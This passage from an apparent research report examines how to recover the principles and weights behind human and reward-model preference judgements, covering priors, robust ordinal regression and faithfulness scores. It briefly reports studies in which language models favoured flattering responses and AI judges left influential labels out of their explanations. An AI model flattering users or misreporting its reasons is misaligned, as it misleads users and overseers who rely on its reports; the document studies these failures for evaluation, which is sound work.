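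The other assumption is that the effect of the accidental changes on the reward does not depend on the quality under study. Making unhelpful responses helpful can also have a different effect from making helpful ones unhelpful, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. If they differ, a single weight for helpfulness would hide the difference.

The simple comparison of averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on widely used reward models than the double rewrite did. The researchers suggest that the well-known bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method.

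Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double rewrite in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to compare AI models with people. They edited responses to 100 queries for each of five qualities: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged each pair. Models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. The language models picked the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

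A majority of three people is a noisy standard, so the disagreement rate needs careful interpretation. If people had no real preference on some pairs and guessed, any model would disagree with their majority on about half of those pairs. The figure for flattery is more informative because people's choices were close to even and the models' were not.

These results also show why weights estimated from an archive can mislead. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. On the edited pairs, the five qualities had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices on average (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). In the training data, jargon may have accompanied real expertise, a link the edits would have removed. Differences in labellers and queries could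 also explain the results.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on edited pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. Researchers can therefore use edited pairs to measure a correlation and, by adding them to the training data, to weaken it.

However, their own example of a length edit shows how hard it is to change length alone. The original response says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. A judge who preferred it might like long answers, or might like being told how much to exercise. Researchers could find such changes by reading a sample of edits or by asking an annotator model to vote on all the other principles,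 and could then discard the affected pairs or correct for the changes.

When a reward model scores the edits, the results show only that model's weights, not the labellers'. The section on faithfulness covers how researchers can also use edits to score a recovered list of principles.

### Asking for reasons

A researcher could ask the judge which principles mattered, though the reasons given may be wrong. The judge might name a principle that nobody had put on the list, or one about a whole pattern of decisions that single comparisons would never reveal. Reasons can also be grounds for choosing one vocabulary over another when the choices fit both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting reasons from labellers to find out what each was trying to judge.

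In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in AI models against known weights. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision, such as choosing between flats, using random weights for five attributes. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then used new choices by the models to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each attribute.

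The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the reports were not just guesses about what people usually want. Training on examples of correct reports for other characters raised the first two correlations to 0.74 and 0.75.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means they account for about 55%. The reports are therefore useful evidence but not a replacement for comparisons. The characters also followed an exact weighted sum of five named attributes, and the questions listed those attributes. A judge of free text would first have to work out which principles it was using.

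Other experiments have found that AI judges leave important influences out of their explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels saying that a response came from a human, an expert or a language model. The labels influenced the verdicts, but the judges' explanations often did not mention them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same general pattern with labels about a response's source, its date and social characteristics. The labels shifted verdicts more on creative writing than on factual questions. A researcher who relied on the explanations would give these labels a weight of zero.

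People's explanations of their choices can also be unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when their choice was swapped for the alternative, a failure called *choice blindness*. If people can accept a choice they never made, an explanation they give afterwards may just justify whichever option is presented as theirs. The paper recommends, among other things, having people commit to explicit criteria before they choose. This makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but it may also change the choice, because someone who has just written down "accuracy" will probably pay more attention to it.

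It is safest to treat a stated reason as a prediction about new comparisons. Suppose the judge in the accuracy file says she cares about accuracy and not at all about detail. If she is right, her weights are 1.5, 0 and 0.5, and she should pick the short accurate answer over the detailed, less accurate one 82% of the time. If her weights are actually 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, she should pick it 62% of the time. About 40 such pairs are enough to check her claim.

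## What priors can and cannot settle

Researchers often cannot collect new comparisons because the labellers have left. To get a single set of weights, they then have to add assumptions. They can use a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each weighting was before anyone looked at the choices. Alternatively, they can use a *penalty*, which makes a fitting routine select some weightings, usually those with smaller weights, over others that fit equally well.

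### Where the prior supplies the answer

In the file on accuracy, detail and kindness, unlimited comparisons fix the weight on kindness at 0.5 and the sum of the other two weights at 1.5. Suppose the researcher gives the weights on accuracy and detail independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Once the sum is known, each of these weights has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Another million comparisons of the same kinds would not change either figure.

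Under this prior, the sum of the two weights is independent of their difference, so the researcher learns the sum from the file but nothing about the difference. When a short, accurate answer is compared with a detailed, less accurate one, the log-odds equal that difference. The 95% range for the prediction is therefore 6% to 94% both before and after the researcher sees the data.

A different prior gives a different answer. If accuracy has a prior standard deviation of 2 and detail keeps 1, the means become 1.2 and 0.3. The researcher could then report that accuracy counts four times as much as detail, but that factor is just the ratio of the two prior variances. Enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior for kindness and for the sum, but not for how the sum divides between accuracy and detail.

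Penalties have the same effect, but they are easier to overlook because software often applies them by default. A squared penalty adds up the squares of the weights. An even split scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, while putting everything on one principle scores 2.25, so a routine with this penalty splits the sum equally. An absolute-value penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs. It rules out weights of 3 and −1.5, which score 4.5, but every split without a negative weight scores 1.5. Which of these splits the routine returns depends on things such as where its search began. Analysts like this penalty because it sets many weights to exactly zero, but in this file a zero for detail would come from the software rather than the data.

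### What would justify the usual assumptions

The table shows what several assumptions imply for accuracy in the same file.

| Assumption | Weight on accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the additive model | any number |
| No weight is negative | 0 to 1.5 |
| No weight is negative, and accuracy counts at least as much as detail | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Only one of the two principles matters | 0 or 1.5 |
| Detail does not matter | 1.5 |

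All of these weightings fit the choices perfectly, so any reason to accept one has to come from outside the preference data. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning by the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl, who accepted restrictions based on prior knowledge or simplicity but urged researchers to resist adding them just to make a quantity identifiable.

Ruling out negative weights is easy to defend for accuracy, since few people choose an answer because it is wrong. It is harder to defend for detail, because many people dislike long answers. If this judge is one of them, her weight on accuracy is above 1.5. The assumption also gives different bounds depending on which principles are used. Applied to substance and economy, the two mixed principles from the earlier example, it means that accuracy has a weight of at least 0.75 and no upper limit.

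Assuming that only a few principles matter also does not always settle the weights. Suppose each of the two principles has a 10% chance of mattering, with a standard normal weight if it does. If the weights sum to 1.5, there is a 47% chance that only accuracy matters, a 47% chance that only detail does, and a 6% chance that both do. The researcher can be fairly sure that only one principle matters, but the two are equally likely to be that one. In the other vocabulary, substance alone explains all the preference data, which corresponds to weights of 0.75 on both accuracy and detail.

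When data are plentiful, a prior that gives each feature some chance of having no effect may still leave a long list of features. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) applied this kind of prior to moral choices, using a method called *Bayesian variable selection*. Its table of weights includes more than 20 three-way combinations of features. One of them, for a boy, a female doctor and a crossing signal, has a weight of 0.255 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

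A related argument favours the model with the fewest interactions. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) points out that if a simpler model fits the choices, it yields every prediction the more complex model does, and possibly more. The paper counts this as an advantage, along with parsimony. But the extra predictions can be wrong. Suppose the file for the judge who values kindness only in accurate answers never pairs two inaccurate ones. A model without interactions fits this file and predicts that the judge will pick the kinder of two inaccurate answers 80% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

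Researchers could instead prefer the explanation with the shortest description, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. "Prefer accurate answers" and "prefer detailed answers" are equally short in English. In computer code, counting words takes only a line or two, but no short program can check facts. If the annotator model treats longer answers as more detailed, a prior that favors short programs would attribute the model's choices to detail rather than accuracy.

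### Borrowing weights from similar people

The assumption that similar people have similar weights can add information, because other people's choices may separate principles that one person's choices do not. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies this assumption to data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model gives each respondent weights on 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, and treats these weights as a draw from a normal distribution for the respondent's group. It also estimates how the weights vary together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, a respondent's answer about infants is evidence about both weights.

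Kim and colleagues fitted the model to eight judgements from each respondent and used it to predict five more. Its predictions improved steadily as they increased the sample from 4 respondents to 128. A version that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it could not use other respondents' answers.

Suppose we apply the same approach to the judge in the accuracy file. Other labellers' comparisons do separate accuracy from detail, and their weights average 1.2 for accuracy and 0.1 for detail, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. Those averages sum to 1.3, while this judge's weights sum to 1.5. Dividing the extra 0.2 equally gives her estimated weights of 1.3 for accuracy and 0.2 for detail, each with a standard deviation of 0.21. These estimates are useful if she resembles the other labellers, but misleading if she is unusual in liking long answers.

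If all the labellers saw only pairs in which accuracy and detail favour the same response, the group's average split between the two would be as undetermined as a single labeller's. Pooling their data would not solve the problem, because a prior on the group average would then decide the split. This is less of a problem for the Moral Machine because it can combine its characters at random.

### Fixing the list in advance

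A fixed list of features is a very strong prior because it gives every unlisted feature a weight of exactly zero. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and sufficient detail. They used a language model to score each response on each feature, then used penalized logistic regression to fit a weight for each feature and another for length.

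This made the results more stable. Go and colleagues trained two copies of their model on separate halves of 20,000 comparisons, then had one copy pick the best of up to 256 responses. The two copies gave the chosen responses much more similar scores than two copies of an ordinary preference model did. On one dataset, Claude 2 preferred the responses their model picked to randomly selected ones 81% of the time, compared with 59% for those the ordinary model picked.

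However, the stability of the weights is not evidence that they describe the raters. A squared penalty also returns 0.75 and 0.75 for the accuracy file every time. The weights changed when a different model scored the features. With GPT-3.5, the largest were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for detail and 0.187 for factuality. With Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model, the largest was 0.420 for "fail-to-consider-context", followed by detail and factuality. The scale for that feature probably runs opposite to its name, because the better answers in the paper's examples score higher on it. Otherwise, the weight would mean that raters like answers that ignore the context.

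The weights also depend on which features are included. Both datasets recorded which response was more helpful, so a feature called "helpfulness" nearly restates the raters' choice. Any weight assigned to it is no longer available to factuality or detail, although these may be why the raters found a response helpful.

Comparing a fixed list of principles with a more flexible model can reveal that the list is missing something. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) looked for moral dilemmas on which a neural network predicted people's choices much better than a model with such a list. In some of these, people overwhelmingly preferred to save a human, while the simpler model predicted the opposite. Adding six features raised the simpler model's accuracy to 77.1%, close to the network's. The comparison can only find omissions that hurt prediction, so it would not reveal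 that a list omitted factual accuracy if the list included detail and the more detailed answer was always the more accurate one.

### Separating values from mistakes

A more general argument says that simplicity cannot even separate what people value from the ways in which they err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from three premises:

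1. A person's behaviour comes from the person's values, written as a reward function, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases.
2. An observer knows what the person would do in every situation, but has no other information.
3. One explanation is simpler than another if a shorter computer program can produce it, in a language that expresses certain basic operations briefly.

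The first two premises already imply that any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Seeing the person in more situations would resolve the ambiguity between accuracy and detail, but not this one, because here the observer already knows all the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether simplicity would rule out three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. In the first, the person values nothing and simply behaves as observed. In the second, the person values doing exactly what they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the person hates doing what they do and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Any correct explanation of the person can generate their behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that behaviour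 into any of the three. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest correct explanation.

A similar trick works on the sensible explanation. If someone values kindness and pursues it imperfectly, reversing both the values and the planner gives a person who values cruelty and is almost as bad as possible at achieving it. This reversed explanation produces the same behaviour with a program of about the same length.

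Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be much longer than the absurd ones to show that a simplicity prior would select the wrong one, but they only conjecture that it is. A full account of human bias would have to include many details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person, and nobody has yet found a simple procedure for separating values from biases.

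These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but they do not show that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might well contain real values and real biases. The same reasoning also applies to physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Most people do not conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

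The results about similar length also leave room for a simplicity prior to strongly favour one explanation. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. A ten-bit difference is tiny compared with the length of a full description of a person, but it makes the shorter explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. Reversing both the values and the planner probably adds a few bits, which would favour the sensible version. But the size of the difference, and even its direction, can depend on the programming language, and observing the person could not correct a bad choice of language.

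Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values takes *normative assumptions* about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### From behaviour in general to weights

The additive model already contains such an assumption. It requires the consistency b to be positive, meaning the judge tends to pick the response she values more. Without that requirement, a judge with weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness and a b of 1 makes the same choices as a judge with weights of −2 and −1 and a b of −1, who dislikes both qualities and tends to pick the response she likes less. We rule out the second judge using what we know about people, because the comparisons fit both judges equally well.

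Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is not an obstacle for an auditor who only wants to describe what influences a reward model, because that description does not require separating values from errors. If the model adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the longer response, length influences it, whether or not anyone would call that a mistake.

Suppose a labeller picks the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. She might value length with a weight of 0.4, or she might not value it at all and mistake length for effort. Both explanations predict the same choices on every comparison of text she could see, which is an obstacle for a developer who wants a system to act on what labellers care about. The developer could tell her about the pattern and ask whether she endorses it, but that relies on the reasonable but normative assumption that her considered opinion is better evidence of her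 values than her choices are.

### Reporting what every compatible weighting implies

Researchers can also report what all the compatible weightings have in common instead of picking one. In decision analysis, this is called *robust ordinal regression*. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, developed a version for people ranking many options on several criteria. The person compares a few familiar options, and the method considers every additive scoring rule that agrees with those comparisons and never lowers an option's score for doing better on a criterion. Greco and colleagues argue that picking a single compatible rule is either arbitrary or a burden on the person, who may not know how to interpret the rules.

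The method produces two relations. Option A is *necessarily* preferred to B if A scores at least as high under every compatible rule, and *possibly* preferred if it does so under at least one. To test for a necessary preference, a computer checks whether the smallest possible value of A's score minus B's is at least zero. To test for a possible preference, it checks the largest value instead. Before any comparisons, A is necessarily preferred only if it is at least as good on every criterion. As comparisons accumulate, necessary preferences become more common and possible ones rarer.

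Applied to the accuracy file with no negative weights, the method gives the following results. Votes are in the order accuracy, detail, kindness.

| Votes | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction | Is the first response necessarily preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 82% | Yes, though possibly only tied |
| (1, 0, −1) | 38% | 73% | No |
| (1, −1, 0) | 18% | 82% | No |
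| (1, −1, 1) | 27% | 88% | No |

Researchers can fill in this table by checking only two weightings. Each log-odds changes linearly as weight moves from accuracy to detail, so its extremes are at the two ends, where accuracy has a weight of 0 or 1.5. If the judges at those two weights agree on a comparison, so does every judge in between. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) describes a way to find the smallest set of scoring rules that represents all the agreements and disagreements in this way. Showing a developer two extreme judges, one indifferent to accuracy and one indifferent to detail, is probably clearer than showing one judge at 0.75 with an error bar.

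The table relies on choice frequencies, which the original method does not use. These frequencies fix kindness's share of the total weight at 25%. If the researcher knew only which response usually wins in each of the file's three patterns, that share could be anywhere between 0 and 50%.

Real judges also contradict themselves, and then there may be no scoring rule that fits every statement. Greco and colleagues suggest that the judge may have made a mistake, may be using a hidden criterion, or may not be adding up criteria at all. The analyst can allow a limited total error or look for the smallest set of statements to remove so that a rule fits the rest. If there are several such sets, the judge has to choose between them. Removing contradictions from preference data also discards information, because the analyst infers the size of the weights from how often choices contradict each other.

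### Importance across equally good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply a similar idea to models that fit almost equally well. They measure how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling that feature across the data and dividing the model's prediction error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not use the feature, and a ratio of 2 means its error doubles. They report the lowest and highest ratios among models whose error is close to that of a reference model.

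"All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful" studies COMPAS, a commercial model that predicts reoffending and whose workings are secret. The paper examines how much other models could rely on race and sex while still reproducing COMPAS's scores well, and concludes that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the main factors. An auditor could do the same with a reward model whose scores are public. The resulting range of reliance is sure to include the hidden model's own reliance only if at least one of the models considered fits the scores well and relies on the feature to the same degree.

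For the accuracy file, we use the pairs in which kindness favours neither response, and we measure error by the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Reliance on accuracy is 1.0 for a judge who cares only about detail, 1.2 for one who splits the weight evenly between detail and accuracy, and 2.0 for one who cares only about accuracy. An auditor who assumes that no weight is negative can therefore report only that the reliance is between 1.0 and 2.0.

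This range can stay wide even when the weights are identifiable. In the earlier example where accuracy and detail conflict in 1% of comparisons, moving all the weight from accuracy to detail raises the log loss by only about 2%. An auditor who counts any model within 3% of the best as equally good would therefore report a reliance on accuracy from 1.0 to at least 2.0. More data would not narrow the range unless the auditor also tightened the 3% tolerance, so anyone who reports such a range should also state the tolerance.

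When features overlap, Fisher and colleagues suggest a second measure, which scrambles a feature only among cases that match on all the others. In the accuracy file, comparisons with the same vote on detail also have the same vote on accuracy, so this scrambling changes nothing, and accuracy and detail each get a ratio of 1.0 under every weighting. Scrambling both votes together, so that they still match each other, gives a ratio of 2.0 under every compatible weighting. The auditor can tell from this that the choices depend heavily on accuracy and detail as a pair, but not how much they depend on either one. Someone who saw only the two separate ratios might wrongly conclude that neither principle matters.

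## Scoring whether recovered principles are faithful

Suppose the labeller behind the file on accuracy, detail and kindness gives them weights of 1.5, 0 and 0.5, so she ignores detail. A developer trains a reward model on her choices. Length is easier to detect than truth, so the model learns weights of 0, 1.5 and 0.5. An auditor then lists two principles, "prefer the more detailed answer" and "prefer the kinder answer".

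This list describes the file and the reward model correctly, but not the labeller. In the file, the more detailed answer won 82% of the time when kindness favoured neither response, and 73% of the time when kindness favoured the other one. If the auditor replaces "detailed" with "accurate", the list still describes the file correctly, but it now describes the labeller correctly instead of the reward model.

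An auditor therefore has to decide, before computing a score, whether the recovered principles are meant to describe the preference data, the labeller or the reward model. More comparisons of the same kind can test a description of the data. Testing a description of the labeller or the reward model requires different kinds of questions or, for the reward model, examining its internals.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's faithfulness from its *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to people. For example, a program that learns from human-written explanations may produce convincing text that has nothing to do with how the model reached its decision. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation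 may be the worst possible outcome in that case. The principle "Prefer accurate answers" carries a similar risk, since most readers would expect a sensible labeller to want accuracy.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

Moral philosophers have the same problem with theories of right and wrong. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by two components: which properties of the options matter in each situation, and how sets of these properties rank against each other. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every alternative. In this report's terms, the properties are the principles, and the ranking corresponds to the weights and the combination rule. Dietrich and List show that a theory's verdicts often do not determine its two components, so different theories can permit exactly the same acts for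 different reasons.

One of their examples, inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, has three options: curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or saving several billion from a very slight one. Someone might choose the 10,000 over the one, the billions over the 10,000, and yet the one over the billions. Temkin would take this as evidence that "better than" can be circular.

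Dietrich and List explain the same three choices without a circular ranking. They assign the options a total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, and also consider whether an option is disrespectful. Saving the billions is disrespectful only when curing the terminally ill person is also possible. More welfare is better, but any option that is not disrespectful ranks above any option that is. Both explanations reproduce all three choices.

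If anything can count as a property, then "being this option in this situation" can too, and any set of verdicts will fit some theory. The equivalent for preference data is a constitution with entries such as "when asked about the bakery plan, prefer response A", which would reproduce all the data without explaining them. Dietrich and List conclude that we have to decide which properties are admissible before we can usefully ask whether an explanation of this kind exists.

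Psychologists met the problem when they fitted formulas to expert judgement. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, pointed out that even a formula that predicted a judge's decisions perfectly would not be shown to describe the judge's mental process. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, so a chemical formula describes each mineral correctly but incompletely. A formula fitted to a judge's decisions is incomplete in the same way.

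### Whether the difference matters

Some people think the choice between equivalent accounts is unimportant. Dietrich and List attribute this view of moral theories to Jamie Dreier and compare it to instrumentalism in science, which treats theories as tools for accommodating observations. Hoffman had a similar view of his own formulas. The problem did not trouble him, because a model can be scientifically useful without resembling what happens inside the judge. On the other side, Dietrich and List quote Douglas Portmore, who holds that moral theories are "in the business of specifying what makes acts right". On his view, two theories that give the same verdicts can still be rivals.

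The instrumentalist view is most convincing when two accounts agree on every possible case, but accounts that fit the same data often disagree on other cases. Hoffman gives the example of a judge whose ratings fit both X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which he treats as the same quantity. They are equal only when X + Y is zero or more, because the square root is never negative. If X is −1 and Y is −2, the sum is −3 and the root is 3.

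The two explanations of the medical choices also differ in what they permit when all three options are available. On the account that includes disrespect, the only permissible option is to save the 10,000, because saving the billions is disrespectful and curing one person produces less welfare. On the circular account, each option is worse than one of the others, so none is permissible under Dietrich and List's rule.

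Some explanations predict the same choice for every pair of texts, so a researcher can tell them apart only by changing something other than the texts. For example, a labeller may prefer longer answers because she values length or because she mistakes it for effort. If a researcher tells her how much work went into each answer, her choices should change only if she cared about effort.

With a reward model, a researcher can change the internal workings. The earlier judge with weights of 3 on accuracy and 1 on detail makes the same choice on every possible pair as a judge with weights of 4 on substance and 2 on economy. Suppose a reward model makes these choices and computes each of its principles in a separate component. If the components are accuracy and detail, switching off accuracy leaves a model that prefers detailed answers. If they are substance and economy, switching off substance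 leaves 2 × (a − d)/2 = a − d, so the model prefers accurate answers and penalises detail. The two descriptions can therefore predict different choices after a component is switched off, although no comparison of texts would distinguish them in the intact model.

Whether two accounts are equivalent therefore depends on what a researcher can change. If nobody can run an experiment that distinguishes them, a developer who only wants predictions can use either. But an auditor who presents one as the labeller's reasons still goes beyond the evidence.

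Jacovi and Goldberg find that some tests of faithfulness rely on the opposite assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption but do not defend it. Under it, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. A perfectly faithful method would fail this test on the two versions of the reward model above, because it would explain them differently.

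### Scores based on choices

The simplest score compares reconstruction accuracy with a control:

gain = A(list) − A(control)

A recovered list of principles can be scored by how much it improves an executor's accuracy in reconstructing held-out choices, compared with the same executor given no list or an irrelevant one. A list raises this score only if it changes the executor's choices, so even a faithful list gains little if the executor already shares the judge's preferences. The score also cannot distinguish between two principles that always favor the same option.

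Accuracy also needs an upper reference point, because no list of principles can predict a judge's random errors. Hoffman had people rate the same profiles twice. For one judge, the best weighted sum had a correlation of 0.829 with the ratings, and the reliability of the ratings was 0.836. Dividing 0.829 by the square root of 0.836 gives 0.907, the expected correlation if the judge were perfectly consistent. The square of 0.907 is 0.82, so about 18% of the consistent variation was left for a better formula to explain. For another judge, the corrected correlation was slightly above 1, so no consistent variation was left to explain.

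A second score counts only the difficult cases:

conflict accuracy = correct predictions on conflicts / number of conflicts

A conflict is a comparison in which at least two principles favor different responses. Scoring only on conflicts removes the easy pairs that almost any weighting gets right, but it helps only if the conflicts are between the principles in dispute. In the accuracy file, every conflict sets accuracy and detail together against kindness, so all the compatible weightings get the same score. The score also depends on whose principles define a conflict, since a list with one principle never produces a conflict. To compare two lists fairly, a researcher should score both on the same conflicts.

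With a simulated judge, the researcher knows the right answer and can measure the error in the weights directly:

weight error = Σ |estimated w_k − planted w_k|

Both sets of weights have to be on the same scale. For written lists, the researcher can also count how many planted principles the method recovers and how many it lists that were not planted.

These scores evaluate a method rather than a particular list from real data, and a method can do well by luck. A fitting routine with a squared penalty always returns 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5 for the accuracy file. Its error is 0 if those are the planted weights but 1.5 if the planted weights are 1.5, 0 and 0.5, even though both sets of weights produce the same choice frequencies in the file. A fair test would therefore plant many different weightings and several combination rules, in comparisons with the same gaps as the real data. It would also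 need planted principles that conflict, unlike those in *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

### Scores based on deletions and edits

Deleting a principle shows whether the executor was using it:

effect of principle k = average of |P(c) − P₋ₖ(c)|

Here P(c) is the predicted probability for comparison c with the full list of principles, and P₋ₖ(c) is the predicted probability without principle k. A researcher can also reverse the principle instead of deleting it. Either way, the test measures only how much the executor relies on the principle. If deleting "prefer detailed answers" changes the predictions a great deal, the executor was following that principle, but the labeller may never have cared about detail.

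Deleting a principle can also have a misleadingly small effect. A language model may still prefer kind answers after someone deletes "prefer kind answers", because it prefers them anyway. Overlapping principles also mask each other's effects. If accuracy and detail each have a weight of 0.75 and agree on a pair, deleting either one lowers the prediction from 82% to 68%, while deleting both lowers it to 50%.

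Jacovi and Goldberg describe two measures that apply the same idea to the text a model reads. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's output changes when the researcher removes the parts of the text that the explanation ranks highest, and *sufficiency* is how much it changes when only those parts remain. They note that explanations of this kind assume each part contributes independently, an assumption they do not necessarily endorse. It fails for a judge who values kindness only in accurate answers.

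To find out about the judge, a researcher has to change the responses and not the list. The score is then the gap between what the list predicts for each edit and what the judge does:

edit error = average of |predicted choice rate − observed choice rate|

The judge chooses between the original response and a version that differs in one quality. The score measures how accurately the size of each quality's influence on the judge's choice is estimated, provided the edits change nothing else.

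*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a pass-or-fail version of this test to three reward models. An explainer reads two responses and names behaviours that might explain why their scores differ. A language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The evaluation used 300 new pairs with three behaviours each. It also measured how often the explanations predicted which response the reward model had preferred. The table gives the results for the reward model FsfairX.

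| Source of the explanations | Predict the preference | Pass both edits |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes from a fixed set | 74.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| Small model trained on the results of such edits | 91.6% | 48.4% |

The fixed attributes and GPT-4o tie on prediction but differ widely on the edits, so the prediction score alone would not have shown the difference. Even the trained model's behaviours failed at least one edit more than half of the time, and no explainer reached 50% on any of the three reward models.

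The pass rates are hard to interpret without a control. If edits moved the score up or down at random, a behaviour would pass one edit half of the time and both about a quarter of the time. The fixed attributes passed each single edit only 27% to 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Many of these failures probably have another cause, such as attributes that did not distinguish the two responses. Running the same test with irrelevant behaviours would show how high a pass rate must be to be meaningful.

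The trained model also learned from edits of the same kind, although a different language model wrote them, so it may partly have learned to name behaviours that are easy to edit. Its better predictions of the original preference are more reassuring, because the training did not target them directly.

He and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful by adding behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding, to losing responses and training the reward models further on the result. FsfairX's score on a test of resistance to such behaviours rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the explanations account for about three points of the gain. For another reward model, Skywork, the difference between the two kinds of training was only 0.4 points.

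An explanation can be useful without being faithful, however. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help people make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but they would not reflect the model's reasoning.

A pass-or-fail test also does not measure how large an influence is, and it covers only the behaviours the explanation names. An explanation that names a minor influence and omits the main one can therefore pass every time. A test of a whole list of principles should include edits to qualities that are not on the list.

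### Stability, ranges and endorsement

A researcher can rerun the method with a different random seed, annotator model or executor and measure how often the results agree. If the results differ a lot, at least some must be wrong or incomplete. But two runs can describe the same judge in different words, as with substance and economy, so comparing their predictions on a wide variety of pairs is better than comparing their wording.

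Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the results are right, because runs can share a mistake. Suppose each run's estimate of a weight has the same bias B, plus a random error with variance V. The average of n independent runs then has an expected squared error of

B² + V/n.

For example, several annotator models might all wrongly label long answers as accurate, making the estimated weight on accuracy 0.6 too high. If the random error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.45 for one run and 0.361 for the average of 100 runs. The average has a standard error of only 0.03, but it is still about 0.6 too high. Unlike further runs, having people fact-check a sample of answers would reveal the problem.

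The width of the range reported for a weight is a useful score only alongside a check on whether the range contains the true value. Simulated judges can provide that check. Suppose four simulated judges have accuracy weights of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and each judge's accuracy and detail weights add up to 1.5. All four produce the same choice frequencies in the accuracy file. A reported range of 0 to 1.5 contains all four accuracy weights, while a range of 0.70 to 0.80 is 15 times narrower but contains none of them.

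Finally, a researcher can ask the judges whether the recovered weights match their own view of how they judged. Hoffman asked people to divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used, and compared the points with weights from a fitted formula. Two of his judges had estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.948 with the first judge's estimates and 0.829 with the second's. The second judge's points closely matched the fitted weights, while the first judge's differed more, so a formula that predicts a judge's estimates better does not necessarily match the judge's own account better.

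Hoffman also discussed a counselling psychologist who had explained in detail how he judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist said some scores mattered mainly in combination. A formula based on his description correlated at 0.88 with his judgements, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. He had also given the combinations more points than the fitted weights supported. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he acknowledged that this was a sample of one.

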